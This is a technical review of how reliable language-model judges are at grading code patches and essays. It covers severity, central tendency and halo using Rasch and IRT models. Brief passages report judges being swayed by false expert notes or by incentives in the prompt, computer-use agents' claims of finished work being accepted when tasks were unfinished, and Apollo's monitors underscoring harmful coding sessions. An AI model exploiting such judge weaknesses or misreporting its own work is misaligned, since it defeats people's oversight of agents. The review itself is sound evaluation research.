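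The study also tested a filter to reduce false rejections. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. If both pass and behave the same, or if the fix breaks a working program, the filter overturns the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on MBPP fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, and no model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points on any benchmark. However, the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, so a team that relies on a judge because it lacks good tests can expect a smaller gain.

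### Accepting faulty patches

Judges of real patches, by contrast, mostly err toward leniency. Li had three models judge patches that 35 agent configurations wrote for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the issue and the patch, but not the test results. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini accepted 66% of the failing patches and rejected 13% of the passing ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash was similar, at 66% and 10%. GPT-6 Sol was stricter, at 40% and 22%.

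On a logit scale, these rates correspond to Sol being about 1.1 logits stricter than GPT-5 mini on failing patches and 0.6 stricter on passing ones. The two figures should be roughly equal if the judges differed only in severity, so Sol is also better at telling good patches from bad.

Some of the failing patches may have been correct, since tests can be wrong. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, check a sample of the patches against the maintainers' fixes. Its verdict contradicted the test result for 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted, and for 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected. Adjusting for these contradictions lowered the judges' average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Faulty tests therefore explain little of the leniency, provided GPT-5.5 doesn't make the same mistakes as the judges.

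*OSReward* (2026) finds the same tendency in judges of computer-use agents, which operate software through its screen. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The usual mistake was accepting an unfinished task. *OSReward* attributes this to judges relying more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots.

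Li tested a similar explanation for patches by adding the agent's final message to the judge's prompt. The false acceptance rate changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, depending on the judge, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges may be harder to mislead when the code is in front of them, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Leniency also appears in ratings of code quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored 54 code directories from 1 to 5. It gave a 4 to a library that contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. It also gave a 4 in two other cases, where human experts gave a 1 and a 2. These three cases were selected, so they can't show how common the problem is, and a model produced the reference scores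 for 39 of the 54 directories.

Wahi tightened the definitions in the rubric to try to make the judge less lenient, but exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46% to 44%. Agreement rose above its starting level only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement from 43% to 52%.

### What decides the direction

The kind of code probably accounts for much of the contrast. The buggy programs in the overcorrection study are short functions, and a careful reader can find the fault in the code itself. A failing patch comes from an agent that was trying to solve the issue, so it often looks plausible, and the reason it fails may lie in code that the judge never sees. That would make false acceptances rare in the overcorrection study and common in the other. Most of the models in the overcorrection study are also older, and newer ones may report fewer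 nonexistent faults. Neither study ran its models on the other's code, so these two explanations are hard to separate.

A judge can also look strict because it applies a higher standard than the reference outcome. Shi and colleagues gave a judge a rubric that asked for more than passing tests, such as fixing the root cause. It rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests for the reported bug, a false rejection rate of 43.5% measured against those tests. The rate was 6% when the reference was the unanimous verdict of three human raters on a smaller set of patches. At least five of the 219 rejections were mistakes, because they cited compilation errors in patches that had passed the tests.

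The same thing happened with Li's customer-service agents, where GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the conversations that were successful by the reference outcome. Sol was prompted to judge whether the agent had followed the company's policy, while the reference outcome depended only on the final state of a database. In nearly a third of its explanations for rejecting one agent's successful conversations, Sol cited a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. That agent did break the rule in every conversation, but breaking it doesn't affect the database check.

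Small changes to the prompt can also shift severity. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had models grade 570 students' code for a computer vision exam. Two people also graded each student, and their two totals differed by an average of 2.6 points out of 35. The researchers then added a short instruction to be harsh, award the lowest defensible score, and never give partial credit for a task that didn't run correctly.

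With this instruction, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of 8 points or more. Three of the 14 gave almost every student zero, so their scores contained almost no information about the students. The leading closed models became stricter but did not default to zero. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.5 to 5.2.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the same instruction made seven of the 17 open models more accurate. They had been too generous under the neutral prompt, so the added severity offset part of their leniency. Habibullah and colleagues point out that a model whose accuracy improves this way is not robust to the instruction.

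A false expert opinion can sway a judge even when the judge can run the code. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools to run programs and inspect files, then added a false note that an expert had already found the agent's work complete or incomplete. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts. A note suggesting failure did more damage than one suggesting success on four of five sets of tasks. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, so which note did more damage again depended on the task.

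An incentive in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), models looking for security vulnerabilities found fewer when the prompt stressed that marking code safe would keep the development pipeline moving. Stressing the consequences of a security breach hardly changed their verdicts, possibly because a model searching for vulnerabilities already takes those consequences into account.

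### An audit of twelve essay judges

The most complete audit of severity covers essays instead of code. In it, Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting scores, which makes it harder to pick favorable results afterward. The design was crossed, meaning the judges scored the same essays.

The main results come from 977 Portuguese essays that students wrote as practice for Brazil's national secondary school exam. The exam has five criteria, each scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. Llama 3.3 gave scores averaging 30 points higher than the human graders' and was the only lenient judge of the twelve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores averaging 189 points lower than the human graders'. The two models differ by 219 points, averaging about 44 per criterion, which is slightly more than one scoring step.

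The judges' correlations with the human scores, by contrast, all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.53 and Llama 3.3 had 0.50, so anyone choosing between them by correlation would have picked Sonnet 4.6, which was 189 points stricter than the human graders.

Two trained raters had scored each of the 1,400 English essays, so the model judges can be compared with people. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%, depending on the set of essays. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the extremes of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two raters are. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations and found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as among the trained raters. The exact ratio is uncertain because each set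 had only two human raters, but it was large in all four sets.

To see whether these differences depended on the rubric's wording, Sunkavalli had 11 judges rescore some of the essays with a reworded rubric. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. Between the judges' strictness rankings under the two wordings, it was 0.89 for the Portuguese essays, which means that about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places. For the English essays it was 0.56, or about 12 pairs, so it was harder to predict which judges would be strict after the rewording. The gap between the strictest and most lenient judges of the English essays remained large, at 26% of the range compared with 33% under the original wording.

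Severity also changed between the two collections. Llama 3.3 was lenient in Portuguese, but in English its scores averaged 19% of the range below those of the trained raters, making it slightly stricter than Sonnet 4.6. The collections differ in language, rubric, scale and type of essay, so the cause is unclear. Replacing the five Portuguese criteria with a single overall score shifted some judges' severity by as much as changing the collection did.

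### Cut-offs and rankings

Severity matters most when a score has to clear a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli found that Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though the human scores would have passed them. In one set of English essays, the share that one trained rater passed and a judge failed ranged from 11% to 86% of the whole set, depending on the judge, with a median of 66%. When the other trained rater replaced the judge, the share was 4%.

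Severity could also change which judge looks best, because some measures of agreement with human scores are lower when a judge is too strict. Sunkavalli tested this with quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half, and checked whether the ranking of the judges changed.

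Correcting for severity reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale. When Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections at random, a reversal had to exceed 0.107 to be larger than chance would produce, so none of the 16 is evidence that severity distorts the ranking. But the test could only have detected reversals above about 0.11, which is about half the range of the judges' kappas (0.18 to 0.38), so smaller real reversals may well exist.

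This result applies to ranking judges, not to ranking the work they grade. When different judges grade different agents, the worse agent can still rank first if its judge is more lenient.

### From essays to code

Severity has the same effect at a cut-off for code as for essays, and judges of code also vary widely in severity. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, had 18 models grade the same 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course. Each answer got 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for almost correct or 1 for correct. The average grade ranged from 0.29 with GPT-4.1 nano, which marked 69% of the answers incorrect, to 0.61 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which marked 21% incorrect. Teachers gave higher grades than any of the models. The models date from 2025 or earlier and graded simple exercises, so the spread among current judges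 of patches could be larger or smaller.

A judge's severity relative to other judges does not carry over from one task to another. Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge of the Portuguese essays, but in Apollo's example it gave the harmful production run the lowest score of the seven judges. The size of the differences between judges may not carry over either. Sunkavalli limited each reply to 100 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left no room to reason before scoring. Judges of code often write out their reasons and can sometimes run the program. The results on overcorrection show that the form of the answer can change the verdict.

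## Central tendency and uneven use of the rating scale

Severity moves all of a judge's scores in one direction. Central tendency pulls high scores down and low scores up, so it can leave a judge's average unchanged. The basic many-facet Rasch model cannot represent central tendency because it uses the same thresholds for all judges. Judges can differ only in severity, which shifts the curve relating quality to score without flattening it as central tendency would.

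Suppose an ordinary judge has the thresholds used earlier (−2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2) and a central judge has thresholds four times as far apart (−8, −2.8, 2.8 and 8). Both have severity 0 and score two patches, a bad one of quality −2 and a good one of quality 2, on a criterion of difficulty 0.

| Judge and patch | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
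| Ordinary, bad patch | 43.6% | 43.6% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| Ordinary, good patch | 0.0% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 4.3 |
| Central, bad patch | 0.1% | 30.8% | 68.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.7 |
| Central, good patch | 0.0% | 0.6% | 68.6% | 30.8% | 0.1% | 3.3 |

The central judge's most likely score is 3 for any patch with a quality between −2.8 and 2.8, so the good patch and the bad one will both usually get a 3.

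Both judges average 3.0 over the two patches, so the basic model gives them the same severity. Suppose most judges on the panel are ordinary, so the shared thresholds are close to theirs. If only the central judge scores the good patch and gives it an average of 3.3, the model will estimate the patch's quality at about 0.4 instead of 2.

As with Judge B in the first section, the resulting mistakes depend on the cut-off. If a project merges patches that score 4 or more, the good patch has an 87% chance of being merged with the ordinary judge and 31% with the central one. If the cut-off is 3, the bad patch has a 13% chance of being merged with the ordinary judge and 69% with the central one.

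### Separate thresholds or separate discrimination

One repair gives each judge *j* its own thresholds:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − αⱼ − τⱼₖ

This version can describe both the central judge and a judge that overuses some other score. In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, Uto and Ueno (2020) fitted separate thresholds to the scores that 34 university students gave one another's essays. One student overused 2 and 4, and another overused only 4. Uto and Ueno also told four extra raters to favor particular scores, and the estimated thresholds reflected those instructions.

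Separate thresholds need more data. On a five-point scale, each judge adds three free parameters, because its four thresholds must sum to zero.

Another repair gives each judge its own discrimination:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = aⱼ(θ − δ − αⱼ − τₖ)

Some researchers have used this parameter to measure central tendency, but Uto and Ueno interpret it as consistency, and the worked example supports their interpretation. A judge with ordinary thresholds and a discrimination of 0.083 also has an expected score of 3.3 for the good patch, but it gives that patch a 3 in only 22% of ratings, a 5 in 24% and a 1 in 12%. This judge is close to guessing, while the central judge is consistent but rarely gives scores outside the middle of the scale. Because their average scores are the same, only the spread of scores distinguishes the two judges.

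Uto and Ueno's own model gives each rater a separate discrimination and separate thresholds. They tested it on simulated scores from ten raters, each of whom graded 30 examinees on five tasks. For six of the raters, they replaced half of the scores at random and pushed scores toward two categories. The typical error in an examinee's estimated ability was 0.21 standard deviations with both features, 0.22 with separate discrimination alone and 0.29 with separate thresholds alone.

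When the six raters overused two categories but did not score at random, the errors were all between 0.15 and 0.16, so separate thresholds made little difference to accuracy. This is probably because ten raters scored every examinee and their habits partly canceled out, which cannot happen when only one judge scores a patch.

### A parameter for central tendency

A third repair keeps the shared thresholds and multiplies them by a number for each judge:

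log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − αⱼ − ωⱼτₖ

*Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) uses this model, which Jin and Wang proposed in 2018. A judge with an ω of 1 uses the shared thresholds unchanged. A larger ω spreads the thresholds out, so the judge overuses the middle of the scale. A smaller ω moves them closer together, so the judge overuses the ends. The central judge in the example has an ω of 4.

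This model needs far fewer free parameters than separate thresholds to describe how judges use the scale. For 12 judges on a five-point scale, it needs 14 instead of 36. However, ω can only stretch or squeeze a pattern that all the judges share, so the model cannot describe one judge that overuses 4 when the others do not.

The model also corrects the quality estimates for central tendency. Jin and Eckes report that in their earlier analysis of two language exams, adding ω moved examinees by an average of about five places in the writing ranking and three in the speaking ranking. The estimates with and without ω were still highly correlated.

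### What infit can miss

To detect central tendency, analysts often fit the basic model with no added parameters and look for raters whose infit is well below 1, meaning that their scores are too predictable. This works only if the criteria are about equally difficult.

Suppose a judge scores a patch of quality 0 and gives it a 3 on each of two criteria. If both criteria have a difficulty of 0, the expected scores are also 3, so the residuals and the infit are 0. If the difficulties are −2 and 2, the expected scores are 4.3 and 1.7. Each 3 is now 1.3 points from its expected score, and the infit is 3.4. The judge gives the same scores in both cases, but they look too predictable in the first and erratic in the second.

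Jin and Eckes measured this problem by simulating 25 raters with known values of ω, who scored 1,000 examinees on four criteria. They then calculated how well ω correlated with infit and with three other measures:

- The residual–expected correlation compares a rater's residuals with the expected scores. It is negative for a central rater, who scores good work too low and bad work too high.
- The threshold spread is the standard deviation of a rater's own thresholds.
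- The score spread is the standard deviation of the rater's raw scores.

| Criterion difficulties | Infit | Residual–expected correlation | Threshold spread | Score spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −0.71 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.93 |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | −0.04 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.95 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.60 | −0.98 | 0.98 | −0.96 |

Low infit is usually interpreted as a sign of central tendency, but when the range of difficulties was widest, raters with more central tendency had higher infit. The rater with the strongest central tendency had an average infit of 0.90 in the first condition and 1.45 in the last. Rubrics for code often combine easy criteria, such as running without an error, with hard ones, such as handling every edge case, so infit is a poor indicator of central tendency in code judges.

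The other three measures did well partly because the simulated raters differed only in severity and central tendency, whereas real judges can also be inconsistent. In the worked example, the judge that was close to guessing would also have a negative residual–expected correlation, since its average scores differ as little between the two patches as the central judge's do. The spread of scores would distinguish these two judges. Over both patches, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 for the central judge, 1.4 for the near-guesser and 1.5 for the ordinary judge.

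Comparing raw spreads is fair only if the judges scored similar work, ideally the same patches.

Low infit can also result from dependence between the scores a judge gives the same essay on different criteria. Infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78 in Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges, and Sunkavalli attributes this to such dependence rather than to widespread central tendency.

### Judges under reworded prompts

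*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fits a graded response model to each judge separately. The model has one quality estimate per item, and separate thresholds and discrimination for each version of the prompt. The judges were seven language models from 2024 and 2025, which graded summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and images. They used an original prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms.

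The study compares judges on four measures derived from the quality estimates rather than on their thresholds, because judges may use different parts of the scale. A judge that gives only scores of 3, 4 and 5 has two thresholds to estimate, while one that uses the whole scale has four.

To measure prompt consistency, the study groups items by the score they received under each of the four versions of the prompt. For each version, it calculates how much estimated quality varies within each group and averages the result over the scores. C_V is the standard deviation of these four averages divided by their mean. A value below 0.10 counts as acceptable.

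The second measure is marginal reliability:

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + mean σ²)

Here θ̂ is an item's estimated quality and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. A value above 0.70 counts as acceptable.

No model met both standards on every criterion. On summary fluency, GPT-4o had a C_V of 0.06 and GPT-4o mini had a C_V of 0.60. Image judges were the most sensitive to wording, with C_V between 0.16 and 1.32, although their reliability was high, from 0.80 to 0.96.

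The length of the scale also affected reliability. GPT-4o's reliability in rating the naturalness of dialogue rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. More detailed instructions mainly improved prompt consistency, so a team with an unreliable judge may need to change the scale as well as the instructions.

The four versions of the prompt are nearly identical and the same model answers them all, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time will look reliable.

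The other two measures compare model judges with human raters. The first measures the gap in estimated quality between items given the highest score and items given the lowest, then divides the model's gap by the human gap. This ratio was above 1 for almost every model and task, and reached 3.19 for GPT-4o on naturalness. A ratio above 1 could mean that the model gives extreme scores only to extreme work, or that the human scores are noisier than the model's. The second measure, the distance between the model and human distributions of estimated quality, depended more on the task than on the model.

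### Compression and regression to the mean

Sunkavalli looked for central tendency more directly by checking whether the gap between the judges' scores and human scores changed with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Across all the essays, the 12 judges averaged about 88 points below the human scores, so a constant difference in severity would have put both groups about 88 points below.

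This looks like strong compression, but a perfect judge could produce the same kind of pattern. Human scores contain errors, and the essays with the lowest human scores include many that the graders scored too low by chance. In the simplest model, the average true score of essays with a given human score is

mean + r × (human score − mean)

where r is the reliability of the human scores, the share of their variance that reflects real differences.

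Suppose the mean is 600 and r is 0.7. Essays with a human score of 300 then have an average true score of 390, and essays with a human score of 900 have an average true score of 810. Because of this regression to the mean, a judge that always gives the true score will appear 90 points too lenient on the weak essays and 90 points too strict on the strong ones.

With two independent human raters, the analyst can avoid the problem by grouping the essays by the first rater's scores and comparing the judge with the second rater. In the example, the second rater's scores for the essays that the first rater scored 300 would also average 390, because the second rater's errors are unrelated to the grouping. The perfect judge would then show no compression.

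Sunkavalli ran this check on four sets of English essays with 11 judges. A negative slope means the judges' scores fall further below the second rater's as essays get better.

| Essay set | Range of the scale | Median slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | −0.72 | Compression, in all 11 judges |
| 2 | Not given here | Near zero | No compression |
| 7 | 12 points | −3.28 | Compression, in all 11 judges |
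| 8 | 25 points | +2.04 | The reverse |

Compression is therefore real on some essays, but it depends on the task. On Set 8, which consists of long narratives, the judges exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays. Sunkavalli treats the +62 and −216 for the Portuguese essays as upper bounds because each essay has only one human score, which makes the check impossible.

Even real compression does not prove central tendency in the strict sense. Widely spaced thresholds and low discrimination both flatten a judge's average scores, so Sunkavalli's slopes, which are based on averages, cannot show which one caused the compression. In either case, adding the same number of points to every score cannot remove it.

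### Thresholds out of order

Judges can also underuse the middle of a scale. Swapping the two middle thresholds in the worked example gives −2, 0.7, −0.7 and 2. A 3 is now more likely than a 2 only if the patch's quality is above 0.7, and more likely than a 4 only if it is below −0.7. No patch meets both conditions, so 3 is never the most likely score. For a patch of quality 0, the probability of a 3 falls from 47% to 18%.

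Sachdeva and Boudol found such disordered thresholds when nine models rated 5,990 comments for hate speech. Four of the survey's questions, including those on sentiment and respect, had thresholds in the right order. The questions on insult and status each had one step out of order. The questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide had thresholds in no consistent order.

The models nevertheless agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on a smaller set of 70 comments, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Raters can agree and still have disordered thresholds if they all avoid the same options. For example, the models could agree perfectly while answering only "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree" and never using the three options in between.

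Sachdeva and Boudol estimated these thresholds for the nine models together, so the results do not show which models used the scale unevenly. The question may also be part of the problem, since a comment either calls for violence or does not. The survey's creators had already reduced the genocide question to two categories because its thresholds did not work for human raters. A code rubric that asks for a score from 1 to 5 on whether a patch contains a hard-coded password could have the same problem, and reducing the scale to two categories could fix it.

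### Scores for code

There is little evidence on central tendency in code judges. Apollo Research notes that judges of coding sessions can score minor harms too high and serious ones too low. Four of the seven judges in its two detailed examples did so. Apollo chose those examples to illustrate disagreement, so they do not show how common the pattern is.

Part of the pattern may be an artifact. Any errors in the reference scores would cause regression to the mean. The ends of the scale add to the effect, because a judge can only score too high on a session that deserves a 1 and too low on one that deserves a 10. Serious harms are also scarce, and only 45 of the 2,904 sessions are at 10. A second, independent set of reference scores would allow the check that Sunkavalli used on essays.

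Apollo prefers a harm scale to a yes-or-no verdict partly because users can then choose their own threshold for an alert. Central tendency makes the choice of threshold matter more. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 lowers the good patch's chance of acceptance from 99% to 87% with the ordinary judge, but from 99% to 31% with the judge with central tendency.

Pass/fail verdicts contain no information about central tendency. They have only one threshold, and because a judge's thresholds must sum to zero, that threshold is 0 and multiplying it by ω changes nothing. The central judge would look severe if it reported only whether a patch deserved at least a 4, and lenient if the cutoff were 3.

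## Halo, and scores swayed by how code looks

Halo pulls a judge's scores for a patch on different criteria toward one another, anywhere on the scale, whereas central tendency pulls scores toward the middle. Psychometricians call it true halo when the similar scores are accurate because the criteria overlap. Only illusory halo, in which one impression shapes the separate scores, is a rater error.

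A judge can also respond to something no criterion covers, such as a comment claiming that the code is correct. In the strict sense, halo means that an impression spreads across scores, so this is not halo if the judge gives only a single verdict. Some studies use the word anyway. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, describe a halo effect when the label "refined" makes a judge prefer one of two programs.

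*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three causes of illusory halo in human raters. A rater may apply a general impression to every criterion, let one striking feature dominate, or fail to see how the criteria differ. Clearer rubric definitions are most likely to help with the last.

### Correlating the residuals

The simplest check for halo correlates a rater's scores on one criterion with the same rater's scores on another. It cannot separate true from illusory halo, because good work tends to score well on everything. A better check first removes the effect of the work's overall quality. The analyst fits the many-facet Rasch model to all the raters' scores and standardizes each residual, the difference between an actual score and its expected score. Then, for each rater separately, the analyst correlates the residuals on each pair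 of criteria and averages the correlations.

In the invented example near the beginning, readability affected Judge C's correctness scores. If the rest of the panel is accurate and the two criteria are equally difficult, the expected score on each criterion is roughly the average of the patch's two trusted scores. The residuals below are in points, with correctness first. Standardizing them would hardly change the correlations.

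| Patch | Expected score | Accurate judge's residuals | Judge C's residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | +2.5 / −2.5 | −1.5 / −2.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | −0.5 / +0.5 | +0.5 / +0.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | −2.5 / +2.5 | +1.5 / +2.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Judge C's residuals on the two criteria have a correlation of almost 1. The accurate judge's residuals have a correlation of −1, because the model predicts equal scores on both criteria but most of the patches deserve different scores.

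Real differences between criteria can also produce a positive correlation. Suppose the rubric also scores formatting, and each patch deserves the same score for formatting as for readability. The accurate judge's residuals on these two criteria are then identical, so their correlation is 1 without any halo. The Rasch model gives each patch only one quality value, so anything else that readability and formatting share stays in the residuals. The residuals on both criteria still have a correlation of −1 with those on correctness, so the average over the three pairs is −0.33. Real structure in the code can therefore look like halo in one pair of criteria and make actual halo hard to detect from the average.

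A judge that disagrees with the panel for good reason can also appear to show halo. If only one judge recognizes which patches are good on every criterion and which are bad on every criterion, its residuals on all the criteria will rise and fall together, so its halo estimate will be high even though its scores are right.

As with central tendency, halo lowers a rater's infit when the criteria are about equally difficult and raises it when their difficulties vary widely, so infit can't replace this test.

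### A model with two classes of rater

Eckes and Jin tried to separate true from illusory halo with a mixture model that Jin and Chiu had developed. It assumes that every rater belongs to one of two classes. Normal raters treat each criterion *i* as having its own difficulty and thresholds. Halo raters treat all the criteria as one general criterion, with difficulty δ* and thresholds τ*ₖ:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − (1 − xⱼ)(δᵢ + τᵢₖ) − xⱼ(δ* + τ*ₖ) − αⱼ

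For a normal rater, xⱼ is 0 and the formula reduces to the Rasch model. For a halo rater, xⱼ is 1 and the formula no longer includes the individual difficulties. Because the difficulties of the criteria sum to zero, δ* is 0.

Suppose a judge of severity 0 grades a patch of quality 0 on the five-point scale used earlier. The criterion "runs without an error" has a difficulty of −2, and "handles every edge case" has a difficulty of 2. A normal judge's expected scores on the two criteria are 4.3 and 1.7, while a halo judge's expected score is 3.0 on both. The chance of two 3s is 11.9% × 11.9%, or 1.4%, for the normal judge and 47% × 47%, or 22%, for the halo judge, which is about 16 times as likely.

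Two 3s could also come from a judge with central tendency. Scores on better and worse patches help separate this judge from a halo judge, which will give an excellent patch high scores on both criteria. But if the criteria have the same difficulty and thresholds, normal and halo judges have the same expected scores, and the model cannot distinguish them.

Eckes and Jin fitted the model with a Bayesian method that draws thousands of plausible sets of parameter values. A rater's estimated x is the share of draws that put the rater in the halo class, and a rater with a value above 0.5 is classified as showing halo. In Jin and Chiu's simulations, this rule classified more than 99% of raters correctly.

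The results on real scores were less clear. Among the 18 raters of the 307 German essays discussed earlier, only one had an x above 0.5, and that estimate was very uncertain. In a second set, 12 raters scored 206 essays on nine criteria. Five had an x above 0.5, but the evidence was strong for only three, with values from 0.95 to 1. The mixture model did not fit better than the basic Rasch model in either set. Using the mixture model moved essays in the second set by less than one rank on average, compared with about three and a half ranks when Eckes and Jin earlier adjusted the same data for central tendency.

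These data were a hard test of the method because most raters in the second set scored only 30 essays, and the nine criteria differed in difficulty by no more than 1.3 logits. The method could work better for grading code, since rubrics for code often mix much easier and harder criteria, and a language model can grade thousands of patches.

The mixture model also defines halo narrowly. Suppose a judge always scores edge-case handling lower than another criterion because few patches handle every edge case, but its overall impression of each patch still affects both scores. This is halo in the ordinary sense, but the mixture model would probably class the judge as normal because its scores reflect the difference in difficulty between the criteria. The correlation of residuals could reveal the shared impression.

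### Essay judges and trained raters

Sunkavalli calculated the average residual correlation between the five criteria for the Portuguese essays, separately for each of 12 judges. It ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with a mean of 0.26. The correlations between raw scores were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, mainly because strong writers do well on several criteria.

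Sunkavalli compared the judges' 0.26 with the residual correlations of trained human raters, who were available only for the English essays. The raters' correlations ranged from 0 to 0.07 on Set 7 and were 0.26 on Set 8, averaging 0.15 overall. Sunkavalli had decided in advance to count a gap of more than 0.10 as excess halo in the judges, and the gap was 0.116. But the judges and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria.

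Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the trained raters, and for each set fitted a single model to the scores from both judges and raters.

| Essay set | Range of the judges | Median judge | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result. The typical judge now showed a weaker halo effect than either human rater, and no judge showed a stronger one than the human rater with the stronger halo effect.

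The reversed result is also uncertain. The trained raters' correlations rose from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, even though their scores had not changed. This is probably because the 11 judges outnumber the two people, so the estimated quality of an essay mostly reflects the judges' opinion. When a person thinks an essay is better overall than the judges do, that person's residuals rise on every criterion at once. The human scores for the Portuguese essays also had a high residual correlation, 0.48, when analyzed alongside the 12 judges.

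Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, in response to an outside review, and acknowledges that an opposite result might not have prompted the check. Sunkavalli therefore considers it an open question whether judges have more halo than trained raters.

### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

Scoring each criterion in a separate call prevents a judge's score on one from directly influencing its score on another. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models rescore 125 Portuguese essays this way on the five criteria. The residual correlation fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

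Such correlations matter because they make a total score less reliable. If the errors on K criteria each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of the average error is

σ²[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

If the errors on five criteria correlate at r = 0.31, the error variance of their mean is 0.45σ², where σ² is the error variance of a single criterion. This is about the same as for 2.2 criteria with independent errors. With an r of 0.16, the variance is 0.33σ², equivalent to about three independent criteria. Both figures assume that the residual correlations reflect errors rather than real structure in the essays.

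Part of the drop could come from extra random error, which weakens any correlation. Two scores share the same random variation only if they come from one call. Separate calls also can't remove a halo effect that recurs each time the model reads the essay. Similarly, Eckes and Jin note that when different people score each criterion of an essay, the same striking feature may still influence every rater.

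Scoring the criteria together can change verdicts in other ways. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the verdicts a model gives on each criterion alone with those it gives when scoring the whole list at once. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 89% of the criteria, but only 36% of the conversations had no changes. Random variation explains little of this, since repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time. Reordering the list could also reverse a verdict. Not all of these changes are halo, because a criterion's neighbors can make its verdict more different from theirs as well as more similar.

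The same study trained models to give each criterion the same verdict in a full list as when judged separately. For Qwen3-8B, the share of science answers with no changed verdicts rose from 22% to 59%. For Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations, it stayed at 36%. The training uses the model's own separate verdicts as the standard, so it can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

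Grading each rubric point in a separate call can make a model much stricter about code. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) graded 80 students' Java programs, mainly with GPT-4o, using a rubric worth 35 marks. With the whole rubric in one call, the model's scores averaged 2.9 marks above the human graders' and correlated with them at 0.91. With one call per point, the scores averaged 11.5 marks below the human graders', and the correlation fell to 0.74. Pathak and colleagues explain that a model checking a single point tends to give it no marks unless the code meets it completely.

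The two prompts also differed in that one asked for marks and the other for a yes or no on each point, so the separation may not account for the whole effect. Subtracting a constant from the judge's severity could correct the 11.5 marks on average but could not restore the lost correlation. A team that switches to separate calls therefore needs to recheck accuracy as well as halo.

Some evaluations already use separate calls despite the extra cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so for its main results, citing research on halo in human raters.

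### Halo in rubrics for code

No published study appears to have measured illusory halo across the criteria of a code rubric. The nearest evidence comes from *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), in which a Llama 3 judge ranked summaries of Java code on five criteria. The rankings for accuracy, adequacy, code context and design pattern correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while the ranking for conciseness correlated at 0.40.

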